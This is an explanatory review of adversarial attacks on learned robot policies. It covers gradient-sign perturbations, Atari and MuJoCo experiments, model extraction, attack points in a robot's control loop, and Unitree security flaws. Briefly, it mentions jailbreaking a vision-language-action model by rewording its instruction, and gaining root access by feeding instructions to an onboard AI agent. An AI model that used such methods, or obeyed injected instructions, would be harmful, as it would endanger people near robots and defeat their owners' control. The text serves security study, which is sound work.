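# Attacks on learned robot navigation and motion-control policies: what carries over from games

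## Learned policies and the attacks first shown on games

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is the function that turns what a machine currently observes into its next action. A learned policy is a neural network whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set in training, not from rules a programmer wrote. Such networks play video games, steer wheeled robots around obstacles and move the legs of walking robots.

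Security researchers study two kinds of attack on learned policies. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a policy's input, chosen to make the policy act badly. Model extraction means building a working copy of a policy from its outputs or behaviour, without access to its weights. Researchers developed perturbations on image classifiers and extraction on online prediction services, and in 2017 they showed that perturbations also work against policies that play Atari games. Learned robot policies use the same kind of network, but their inputs come from physical sensors and their actions have to move a body, so the game results do not establish what an attacker could do to a robot.

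### How training produces a policy

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker (the agent) and its environment interact in time steps. It has five parts:

- the states s in which the environment can be;
- the actions a open to the agent;
- the transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the reward R(s, a), a number that scores the action;
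- the discount γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of its discounted rewards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of a reward of 1 at every step, without end, which adds up to a return of 10 when γ is 0.9. Studies of games usually report the undiscounted total reward over one episode, which is one full game.

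A policy with weights θ is a function π(a | s, θ) that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. If the actions form a short list, the network computes one score per action, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the actions are real numbers, such as a steering angle, the network typically outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve, and the agent draws its action from that curve. In practice, the policy usually receives only a partial observation of the state, such as a camera image or a laser scan, so designers often feed in several recent observations together to make up for what a single one leaves out.

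The weights can be set by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and collects rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts θ to favour actions that raised the return. Imitation learning needs no reward. A computer records pairs of states and actions while an expert, such as a person with a joystick or an existing controller, performs the task. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce the recorded action for each recorded state. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, count imitation among the most widely used ways of training robots. An attacker can also use it to copy a game agent, with the victim's policy as the expert.

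### What robot policies take in and put out

A navigation policy gets a robot to a goal without collisions. The policy in *Beyond Specialization* (2026) is trained by reinforcement learning. Its inputs are 1,200 distance readings from a laser scanner with a 270-degree field of view, the direction and distance of the goal, the robot's velocity and its previous command. It outputs three real numbers: a forward speed between −0.5 and 3.0 metres per second, a sideways speed of up to 1.0 metres per second in either direction, and a turning rate of up to 2.0 radians per second. Reverse speed is limited because the scanner has a 90-degree blind spot behind the robot. The policy in *CeDR-Nav* (2026) has much the same inputs but learns by imitating an expert controller.

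A motion-control policy works one level down, at the joints. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained one for the Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. The policy observes 48 numbers: three each for linear velocity, angular velocity, the direction of gravity and the user's command, and twelve each for joint positions, joint velocities and its own previous action. It outputs a target position for each of the twelve motorised joints. Training took about three hours in 4,096 simultaneous simulations, with fifty decisions per simulated second. The policy then walked on the real robot without further training and stayed upright through three kicks to the trunk. The kicks were similar to the pushes included in training, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a disturbance that someone chooses because the policy handles it badly.

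### How a small change flips an action

The standard method for making such a change comes from image recognition. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. An attacker may change each input by at most ε, the perturbation bound, and does the most damage by moving every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of inputs, so small changes to the thousands of inputs in an image can add up to a large change in the score.

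A neural network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one near any given input. The gradient, which measures how fast the output responds to each input, takes the place of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, η the perturbation added to it, y the correct answer, and J the loss that training tries to minimize. The method increases that loss as fast as the bound allows. In the best-known demonstration, with ε at 0.007, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

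A policy has no correct answer to use for y, so attacks usually use the action the policy rates highest, assuming that a well-trained policy is mostly right. The attack then pushes the policy away from that action.

In a toy example, a policy has two actions, "up" and "down", and four inputs between 0 and 1. The score for "up" minus the score for "down" is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the policy goes up when the sum is positive.

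| Input | Original value | Weight | Sign of the gradient | Value after the attack (ε = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | − | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −3 | + | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1 | − | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −1 | + | 0.32 |

Before the attack, the weighted sum is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.1. Softmax turns this into a probability of 0.525 for "up", so the policy chooses "up". The loss is J = −log(0.525), and its gradient is −0.475 times the weights, or (−0.95, 1.425, −0.475, 0.475). The attack uses only the signs of the gradient. Moving each input by 0.02 in the direction of its sign changes the sum to 0.96 − 1.26 + 0.58 − 0.32 = −0.04. The probability of "up" falls to 0.49, and the policy chooses "down".

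There are sixteen ways to add or subtract 0.02 on four inputs, and only this one reverses the choice (two others produce an exact tie). Random noise of the same size would therefore usually leave the choice unchanged. Having so few inputs also makes the attack in this example harder. An Atari policy of the usual design has 28,224 inputs, and by the linear argument a bound of 0.001 with an average weight of 0.005 would produce the same shift of 0.14. The walking policy has only 48 inputs, so an attacker has far fewer small changes to add up, though the argument doesn't establish how large the weights on those inputs are.

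### The Atari experiments

How much an attacker can do depends on what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or none beyond the ability to send inputs and receive outputs. For a policy, the distinction depends on whether the attacker has the weights. The fast gradient sign method needs them to compute the gradient. An attacker without them can train a surrogate model to stand in for the victim, compute the perturbation on the surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the victim.

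Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested attacks with both kinds of access on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used three reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. For each game and algorithm, they trained policies from five random initialisations and attacked up to three of the best. The input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels with values between 0 and 1. DQN policies always take the action with the highest estimated value, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. The researchers therefore converted the estimates to probabilities with softmax, but only to compute the attack.

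With white-box access, perturbations bounded by 0.001 cut the average return by half or more in many game-algorithm combinations. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and those trained with DQN were the most vulnerable. Attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the target policy. Perturbations were less effective when computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm, and weaker still when computed on a policy trained with a different one. Even the weakest of these significantly lowered the score in most games, especially at larger bounds.

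The term "black-box" understates the attacker's access here. In both variants the attacker had the training environment, and in the easier one also the algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture. NIST calls an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights "gray-box". *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives its black-box attacker free use of the unattacked environment to train a substitute policy.

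The perturbation of 0.001 is smaller than the gap between brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image, which has 256 levels about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues point out that their perturbed images, once converted to that format, are indistinguishable from the originals, and they present this as a sign of how subtle the attack is. But because the conversion erases the perturbation, nobody could deliver it by changing what a screen shows or what an 8-bit camera records. An attacker would have to insert it in the program's memory, between the game and the policy.

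Another version of their attack avoids this limitation by concentrating the same total change in a few pixels, altering each by a lot. At a bound of 0.001, the total is enough to turn about 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. In Pong, the best such perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one, which the policy then missed. These concentrated changes did the most damage for a given bound, and they lost little of their effect when computed using a policy trained with a different algorithm.

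Working independently, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on Pong, using A3C. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected play, while fast gradient sign perturbations succeeded at much smaller sizes. Perturbing every tenth frame achieved little, but perturbing about the same number of frames, roughly 120 per game, was very effective when the attack was limited to moments when the policy's estimate of its future reward was high. In Pong, these moments come shortly before a point. A perturbation computed once and reused for the next nine frames worked as well as computing a new one for each frame. This was an early hint that a universal perturbation, one fixed change that works for most inputs, might be possible.

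Later work has not fixed this vulnerability. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that attacks designed against DQN keep much of their effect on policies trained with newer algorithms in strategy games. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the vulnerability of such agents broad and persistent.

### Stealing the model

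Model extraction has a separate starting point, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which considers companies that sell predictions over the internet while keeping the model secret. The attacker has black-box access, does not know the weights or the training data, and tries to build a second model that agrees with the first on all or nearly all inputs.

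Simple models can be extracted with school algebra. If a service returns probabilities, each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, so a model with d inputs and a constant term takes d + 1 queries. The two-action policy in the table has four weights and no constant term, so four well-chosen queries would recover it completely. The researchers trained their own target, a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits, and copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy matched the target on every input they tested. Returning only the chosen label instead of probabilities increased the number of queries needed by a factor of up to 100 but did not prevent extraction.

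Large networks are harder to recover with algebra, and Vassilev and colleagues describe the realistic goal as a different model that performs about as well. Such a copy would satisfy a thief who wants to avoid paying for the original. It might also be enough for a saboteur. The fast gradient sign method needs a model's weights, which black-box access does not provide, but an attacker who has extracted a good copy knows the copy's weights and can use it as a surrogate.

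### Why games were convenient

Atari games made these attacks easy to study. Every pixel lies in a known range, so one number, ε, describes the attacker's strength in every game. The games also have few actions. Pong has six, and Kos and Song found that these have only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing. A slight shift in the policy's action scores can therefore swap one move for its opposite. The emulator advances only when the program steps it, so the attacker has as long as necessary to compute each perturbation. The damage can be measured by the drop in the game score.

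A lost game also does no damage and restarts at once, so Huang and colleagues could average each result over ten games and test every pairing of attacking and target policy. They trained each TRPO and A3C policy for about 200 million steps, in two days or less. A single robot making fifty decisions a second would have to run nonstop for 46 days to take that many steps, and somebody would have to pick it up after every fall.

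In the games, the attacker's main advantage was running inside the program, with access to the observation before the policy received it. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) notes that most published attacks still work this way, altering the observation within a fixed bound, and that this requires real-time access to the agent. An outsider attacking a robot may have none of these advantages. Which of them do the attacks require, and which only made the attacks easier to demonstrate?

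## What changes when the victim is a machine in motion

The attackers in the Atari experiments intervened at one point, in the program's memory between the game and the policy. A robot's data passes through a longer chain of sensors, programs and motors, and different people can access different parts of that chain.

### One control cycle and its points of entry

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked the walking policies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A robot of this kind repeats the following cycle, with a new action every 0.02 seconds in their tests:

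1. Sensors take readings. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures how the body turns and accelerates. Some robots also scan the ground with a laser or a depth camera.
2. A state estimator, which is conventional software, combines the readings into quantities that no single sensor measures well, such as the body's tilt and speed.
3. The policy takes in these estimates, the joint readings and the user's command, and outputs a target angle for each joint.
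4. A low-level controller turns each target into a torque. The usual one is the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, τ = k₁(q* − q) − k₂v, where q* is the target angle, q the actual angle and v the joint's speed. It pulls the joint towards the target like a spring and slows it like a brake.
5. The motors apply the torques, the body moves against the ground, and the sensors measure the result.

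*Keep on Going* (2025) describes the same arrangement for a policy that drives the 29 joints of the G1, a humanoid robot made by Unitree.

| Point in the cycle | What an attacker could do | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| World | Push the robot, or place an object or printed pattern in its way | Presence at the scene |
| Sensor signal | Use light, sound or radio waves to cause false readings | A suitable transmitter within range |
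| Messages between programs | Forge readings, estimates or commands | Access to the robot's internal network |
| Policy | Replace the weights, or the files needed to interpret their output | Write access to storage, or a role in supplying the software |
| Low-level controller and motors | Change the controller's settings, or send rival motor commands | Control of the onboard computer or the motor connections |

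An outsider can attack a machine through its surroundings and the signals its sensors receive, without logging in to any of its systems. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid security, describes one such attack, FusionRipper, in which false satellite-positioning signals bias a vehicle's position estimate without setting off its health alarms. Combining several sensors therefore doesn't guarantee that the estimator will detect a false signal.

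An attacker with access to a robot's network sometimes needs little else to forge messages. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1's programs exchange sensor data in unencrypted messages. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) concerns missing authentication on the same type of channel in Unitree's Go2, a robot dog. Encryption adds overhead because the messages are small and frequent and the processor is busy keeping the robot upright. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) calls for tests of lightweight encryption under that load.

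*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) compares interference at several of these points on one humanoid. The attacks disrupted the mission in 30 of 40 undefended episodes. False IMU readings and rival motor commands each made the robot fall. A slow drift in its position data left it walking, but off its route.

### Actions that shift instead of flipping

In the toy example of the previous section, a perturbation of 0.02 per input reversed the move. A perturbation of 0.01 would have lowered the weighted sum from 0.1 only to 0.03, so the policy would still have chosen to move up.

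Suppose the same sum sets a joint's target angle in radians. The smaller perturbation moves the target by 0.07 and the larger one by 0.14. Because there is no threshold to cross, almost any perturbation changes the action, but often only slightly. In Pong, by contrast, a flipped move sends the paddle the wrong way at full speed. To make a robot fall, an attacker usually has to get many slightly wrong actions to add up.

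### Feedback can absorb an error or build it up

Whether the effects of wrong motion targets add up depends on the closed loop, in which each action changes the next observation. If a wrong target makes the robot lean, the IMU measures the lean and the policy can correct it, but a correction at the wrong moment makes the robot sway more.

A standard model from control engineering illustrates the difference. It is a simplification, not a model of any particular robot:

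x″ + 2ζωx′ + ω²x = ω²u

Here x is the body's lean, u is the error, ω is the natural frequency at which the body sways if left alone, and ζ is the damping ratio, which measures how fast the swaying dies out. A constant error of 1° eventually produces a lean of 1°. An error that swings back and forth at the natural frequency with a peak of 1° eventually produces a swing with a peak of 1/(2ζ) degrees, which is 5° when ζ is 0.1.

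The table assumes this damping ratio, one sway per second and fifty errors per second, none larger than 1°.

| Pattern of the error | Resulting lean |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1°, after a first overshoot to 1.7° |
| Smooth swing at the natural frequency | 5° |
| Abrupt switching between +1° and −1° at the natural frequency | 6.4° |
| Smooth swing at five times the natural frequency | 0.04° |
| +1° or −1° at random, fifty times a second | typically 0.6° |

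The well-timed errors do more damage because each one pushes the body in the direction it is already moving. The lean takes time to build, and the smooth swing produces about 2.3° after one second and 4.8° after five. Random errors mostly cancel, even though each one is the full 1°. A 5° lean would be about nine times the typical response to them, so a tester could run random noise for a very long time without seeing one.

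At a damping ratio of 0.7, the swing at the natural frequency shrinks to 0.7°, less than a constant error produces. A well-tuned controller may therefore not have this weakness, or may have it only in certain postures or gaits, and the attacker has to find out which.

Shi and colleagues saw a similar gap between random and chosen disturbances in simulation. They pushed a walking robot with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, using four standard tests: a constant push, random pushes, pushes of maximum force in random directions, and short impacts. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. An adversary trained to choose pushes within the same limit made the robot fall every time. Its success evidently depended on more than force, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the adversary also chose the direction of each push and reacted to the robot's movements.

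### No pausing and no second try

An Atari emulator waits while the attacker computes, but ANYmal's next cycle begins after 0.02 seconds, so a perturbation that takes longer to compute is designed for an outdated observation. Physical quantities also take time to change, so Shi and colleagues let each false value change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step. Going from zero to the maximum therefore took at least ten steps, or 0.2 seconds.

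The attacker also cannot restart the robot and try again. Even Shi and colleagues, who were working with their own robot, stopped their hardware trials before it hit the ground. Someone attacking another person's robot may get only one attempt and has to prepare it elsewhere.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that can be prepared from recordings of the robot behaving safely, without knowing or querying the policy. From these recordings, the attacker builds a surrogate policy, a model that predicts the next observation, and an estimate of which states are unsafe. During the attack, the attacker uses gradient steps to find a perturbation that makes the predicted next observation look as unsafe as possible. The attacker still has to get this perturbation into the robot's observations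 while the robot is running.

### One epsilon, many units

A single bound suits Atari images, where every input is a brightness. A walking policy takes in angles, speeds and directions, and a bound of 0.05 means something different for each:

- On one component of the gravity direction, it is a tilt error of about 2.9°.
- On a joint angle in radians, it is also about 2.9°.
- On a joint speed, it is 0.05 radians per second, which is negligible for a leg in full swing.
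- On a laser reading in metres, it is 5 centimetres, which matters in a doorway and hardly at all in an open hall.

A false tilt of 2.9° could pass for an ordinary bad estimate, but a false joint angle of the same size would suggest a broken sensor. Shi and colleagues compared ANYmal's tilt estimates with motion-capture measurements and found peak errors of almost 3° on a flat indoor floor, whereas modern joint encoders have negligible errors.

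Designers often rescale the inputs so that each covers a similar range. This helps training but doesn't make the bound fair, because an input's normal range doesn't determine how far an attacker can falsify it. Shi and colleagues instead set a physical limit for each quantity: 3° for tilt and heading errors, 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second for false commands, and 15 newtons for forces on the feet. They did not perturb the joint encoders. Limits like these require judgement about the particular robot and make results hard to compare. An attack bounded at 0.01 in one paper isn't necessarily subtler than one bounded at 0.1 in another, unless both papers perturb the same inputs on the same scale.

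The readings also have to agree with each other. A joint's speed should match the change in its angle, and the vector for the direction of gravity should have length 1. An attack that alters each input separately can produce combinations that no real movement would, and a simple program could reject them. But in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, a filter that rejected tilt readings above 0.35 radians (20°) did not prevent falls. With the limit lowered to 0.22 radians, the robot reached its goal in two of three attacked episodes. A later attack falsified the turning speed instead and kept the error below the filter's threshold.

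### Physical failure and the return

The game studies measured damage by the drop in score. For a robot, the outcomes that matter are falling, colliding and arriving at the wrong place, and cumulative reward can be a poor guide to all three.

An attack that lowers a policy's return may only make the robot walk badly. Shi and colleagues tried the usual formulation, in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. The robot tracked its commanded speed poorly and used larger torques, but it did not fall. The walking reward contains many terms for style and precision, and the adversary could keep gaining from the policy's penalties only while the robot stayed up. An adversary rewarded for falls did make the robot fall, and *Keep on Going* likewise scores its adversary only on the robot's stability.

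A policy can also behave unsafely while its return stays high, so monitoring only the return can miss the failure. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied policies trained to earn reward while respecting a safety limit. One of their attacks, which chose perturbations that increase the reward, was effective at making the policies behave unsafely while their reward held up. For example, if a delivery robot earns reward for speed and a safety rule limits its speed near people, an attack that tricks it into speeding up near them raises its reward and breaks the rule.

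Researchers who test attacks on robots need to count physical failures, such as falls and collisions, directly and report which ones they counted. The return ratio used to score a copied policy can miss these failures, since a copy could match the original's return and still fall or collide more often.

### The same output, a different movement

In a game, action number 2 always means the same move, but the physical meaning of a robot policy's output depends on settings outside the network. This matters most for vision-language-action (VLA) models, because developers train them on data from many robots. These models are large networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. *FAN* (2026) notes that VLA outputs may refer to joints or to the position of the hand, and may give an absolute position or a change from the current one.

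Scale is a further setting. Many of these networks output normalised numbers, which a separate program converts into physical units. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, analyses a common conversion:

a = q₀₁ + z(q₉₉ − q₀₁)

Here z is the network's output, a is the physical action, and q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that action in a training dataset. Suppose the network outputs 0.5 for each of two robots. If the first robot's percentiles are −0.2 and 0.2, the action is 0 and its arm doesn't move. If the second robot's are −0.1 and 0.5, the action is 0.2.

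Tai used recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks in four groups, to test what happens when someone loads the wrong percentiles. Tai normalised each recording with the correct percentiles, converted it back with those of a related dataset, and replayed the result from the same starting position. All the selected recordings succeeded with the correct percentiles. The wrong ones cut successes from 28 to between 2 and 8 in the first group, from 26 to between 0 and 4 in the second, from 28 to 0 in the third, and from 23 to 0 or 1 in the fourth. Even moving the percentiles only a quarter of the way towards one wrong set cut successes in the first group from 28 to 17.

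The experiment replayed fixed sequences on a single simulated arm, not on different physical robots. No policy corrected the arm's movements during the replay, so the figures may overstate the damage in a closed loop. The experiment also involves no attacker. Tai's point is that the percentiles are part of the policy, so a robot that loads different ones runs a different policy, even with identical weights. But an attacker who could edit the percentile file would change every movement without touching the weights, and a check of the weights alone would not detect the change. A thief would need the file too, because a stolen network without it is an incomplete copy of the policy.

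### Why attack the policy at all?

An attacker must break in to edit such a file, and after that may not need adversarial perturbations. *I jailbroke a robot's brain with one sentence*, a post by the developer of a tool for testing VLA models, concedes that most robots in use are more at risk from a hardcoded key than from an exotic attack on the model. In the developer's small simulated test, altering the model's visual input had no effect, but rewording its instruction worked in all ten runs.

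The best-known example is UniPwn, which the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed on 20 September 2025. They found that several Unitree robots protected their Bluetooth setup with keys identical on every unit. According to a paper they wrote with Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, anyone within Bluetooth range could gain root access, meaning full control of the computer's software. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, the official US record of the flaw, lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that an infected robot could infect others nearby. Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes.

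Researchers have found other security flaws in Unitree robots. Makris and Finisterre had earlier found a backdoor in the Go1, and Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that it could expose live camera feeds without a login. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) covered two more flaws, disclosed in August 2026, in a version of the G1. It could not confirm that any firmware release had fixed them. Qu, Xu and Xiao's conference talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, described gaining root access to Unitree robots by feeding instructions to the onboard AI agent.

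Root access would put an intruder in much the same position as the Atari attackers. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) identified the main motion controller and the state estimator among the programs running on the G1. An intruder with root access to the computer that runs them could in principle falsify observations before the controller reads them, replace its commands, copy its files, or record its inputs and outputs to train an imitation.

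An intruder with such access would still need usable weights or a surrogate model to compute a harmful perturbation, and would have to insert it in time. The G1 also has two onboard computers, and controlling one does not necessarily mean controlling the other. Copied files may be hard to read. Mayoral-Vilches broke the outer layer of encryption on the G1's configuration files, but not the inner one, which depends on the individual robot's hardware. The joint paper with Makris and Finisterre does not describe recovering a walking policy's weights, and the proof of concept that Makris and Finisterre published only restarted the robot.

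The objection is nonetheless right about intruders who sabotage a robot. Someone who can send motor commands can make it fall without studying its policy, and would compute a subtle perturbation only to make the fall look like an accident. The objection applies less to an outsider who can reach only the scene or the sensors, or to a customer who copies a policy by using it as intended. Fixing every Bluetooth flaw would stop neither of them. A policy's weaknesses can also matter when nobody attacks. Shi and colleagues made the ANYmal robot fall by combining false speed commands with tilt and heading errors of at most 3°. Neither the commands nor the errors were enough alone, but the robot's state estimator produces tilt errors almost that large without any attack.

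## Small errors added to a continuous controller's readings

Much of the research on false readings in control tasks uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its best-known tasks reward a simulated body for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Ant has four, HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that stays in a vertical plane, and Humanoid is a whole human figure. The policies receive joint angles, speeds and similar numbers, and output joint torques. The attacker works inside the program, as in the Atari experiments, and changes each input by at most ε before the policy receives it. None of the experiments in this section used a real robot.

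### Two objectives when there is no list of actions

The Atari attacks lower the probability of the policy's top-rated action. A policy that outputs torques does not rate a list of actions, so the attacker needs a different objective.

One candidate is the critic. Algorithms such as PPO train two networks side by side: the policy, and a critic V(s) that estimates the return the policy will collect from state s. The attacker looks for the false observation ŝ that the critic rates lowest:

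minimise V(ŝ), with every reading in ŝ within ε of the true reading in s

The alternative ignores values and pushes the policy's action distribution away from its clean one. Suppose the policy draws its action from a bell curve with centre μ(s) and a spread Σ that is the same in every state. The attacker then solves:

maximise (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)), within the same bound

This is the squared shift in the action, measured relative to the policy's own randomness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced it as the maximal action difference attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They also explained that lowering the critic's value can achieve nothing, because V(ŝ) estimates how well the policy would do if ŝ were the true state. The robot is still in s, and the false observation matters only through the action it triggers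 there.

Suppose a wheeled robot drives down a corridor with one metre free on each side. Its steering command is the left distance minus the right distance, so it turns towards the side with more room. Its critic's value estimate is the sum of the two distances, because wider corridors are safer. The attacker can change each reading by 0.1 metres.

| Attack | Left reading | Right reading | Critic's value | Steering |
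|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Lower the critic's value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Shift the action | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 to the left |

The attack on the critic lowers the critic's value as far as the bound allows, but the robot still drives straight on. The attack on the action steers the robot towards the wall without changing the critic's value.

A one-step attack such as the fast gradient sign method can't be used to maximise the change in the policy's action, because both the change and its gradient are zero when ŝ equals s. Zhang and colleagues therefore took several gradient steps and added random noise to them. A large change in action may also do little harm. Their other attack, Robust Sarsa, addresses this by learning a second kind of critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the return after taking action a in the true state s. The attacker then chooses ŝ to minimise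 Q(s, π(ŝ)), the estimated return from the action the policy takes when it reads ŝ.

The attack's effect depended heavily on its objective. On Walker2d, with ε at 0.05, an ordinary PPO policy scored 4,620 without an attack and 4,589 when the attacker lowered the critic's value. Maximal action difference reduced the score only to 4,469, but Robust Sarsa reduced it to 914. On Humanoid, with ε at 0.075, the policy scored 5,271 without an attack, 5,495 under the critic-based attack and 1,140 under maximal action difference.

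### One fixed perturbation, tried on games and on walking

Computing a new perturbation for every observation takes time. Atari adds another difficulty because the policy receives several frames together, so an attacker who waits for the last one has to alter frames the program has already stored. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) avoided both problems in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* by computing a universal perturbation in advance. They tested it on games and control tasks, which allows a direct comparison between the two.

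For a game, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Copy the victim's network and record every state in one episode.
2. Keep only the critical states, where the policy's preference among its actions is stronger than average.
3. Start with a perturbation r of zero. Add r to each of these states in turn and check whether the action changes. If it does not, find the smallest further change that alters the action, add that to r, and trim r to the bound ε.
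4. Repeat until r changes the action in 95% of the critical states, or until a set number of rounds has passed.

The search in step 3 uses DeepFool, an algorithm that treats the boundary between two actions as flat, takes the shortest step across it, and then corrects for the boundary's curvature. The UAP-S variant computes a separate pattern for each of the four frames in an observation, while UAP-O uses one pattern for all four. A cruder attack, OSFW(U), averages the gradient over recorded states and takes the sign of the result.

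Tekgul and colleagues attacked DQN, PPO and A2C policies on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, with white-box access. Random noise had little effect. With ε at 0.004 or more, the UAP-S attack cut the return by over half in every case. At 0.01, every attack destroyed the policy's performance, except against the PPO policy on Freeway. The DQN policy for Pong went from winning 21–0 to losing 0–21 under UAP-S. A bound of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness levels in an 8-bit image, so the change can survive conversion to that format, unlike the 0.001 change in the first Atari experiments.

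The Walker2d and Humanoid experiments used PPO policies that Zhang and colleagues had released. Because actions in these tasks are continuous, the attacker looks for a perturbation r that lowers the critic's value by more than a chosen margin, rather than one that flips the policy's action. Each policy receives a single observation at a time, so UAP-S and UAP-O become the same attack. A universal perturbation here adds a constant offset to each joint reading, as if someone had miscalibrated every sensor by a chosen amount.

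Tekgul and colleagues found that the attacks also worked in continuous control, but needed a bound (ε) of about 0.2 to be effective. The fast gradient sign method, which computed a new perturbation at every step, did the most damage on Humanoid. On Walker2d, the universal perturbation did more damage once ε reached 0.12.

The time available to the attacker is the interval between observations minus the time the policy takes to respond.

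| Victim | Time available | Universal perturbation, during the run | Universal perturbation, beforehand | Fast gradient sign method, during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (DQN) | 16.3 ms | 0.027 ms | 36 s | 1.3 ms |
| Walker2d (PPO) | 7.9 ms | 0.029 ms | 9 s | 0.31 ms |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 7.9 ms | 0.024 ms | 36 s | 0.35 ms |

An earlier attack, OSFW, computes its perturbation from the opening states of each episode. This took 5.3 seconds in Pong and 20 milliseconds in the control tasks, which was too long in both. The fast gradient sign method was fast enough everywhere, so the universal perturbation's advantage over it in control is that the attacker doesn't have to read the observation while the robot runs. However, the universal perturbation is a constant offset, so it can't follow the body's sway and push at the worst moment.

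### Why 0.01 and 0.2 do not compare

The bounds of 0.01 for game-playing policies and 0.2 for controllers are on different scales, so they don't show that controllers are twenty times as hard to fool. A pixel runs from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is a hundredth of its full range. In the MuJoCo tasks, the program divides each reading by its standard deviation, a measure of how much that reading normally varies, before the bound is applied. A bound of 0.2 therefore allows an error of a fifth of a standard deviation. For a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians, the error can reach 0.06 radians, or 3.4°, and for a joint speed with a standard deviation of 4 radians per second, it can reach 0.8 radians per second.

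Many of the Atari perturbations would be very large on the MuJoCo scale. A background pixel in Pong hardly ever changes, so its standard deviation is close to zero, and a change of 0.01 is many times its normal variation. The attacker also has far fewer inputs to change in the control tasks, with 376 for Humanoid and 17 for Walker2d, compared with 28,224 in Atari.

The attack was also weak. Tekgul and colleagues lowered the critic's value, which they acknowledged does not necessarily make the policy choose a worse action. Robust Sarsa had cut a Walker2d policy's return by four fifths with a bound of 0.05, a quarter of what Tekgul and colleagues needed. The comparison is not exact, because Robust Sarsa computes a new perturbation at each step. Still, much of the controllers' apparent robustness probably came from the attacker's choice of objective. Tekgul and colleagues suggested computing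 a universal perturbation that shifts the action distribution instead, but left this for later work.

### The strongest attacker has to learn

To define the worst that an attacker can do, the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues extended the Markov decision process to a state-adversarial one. The extension adds a set B(s) for each state s, containing the false observations that the attacker may substitute for it. The attacker is a function ν that picks one of them. The policy acts on the false observation, while the world moves on from the true state:

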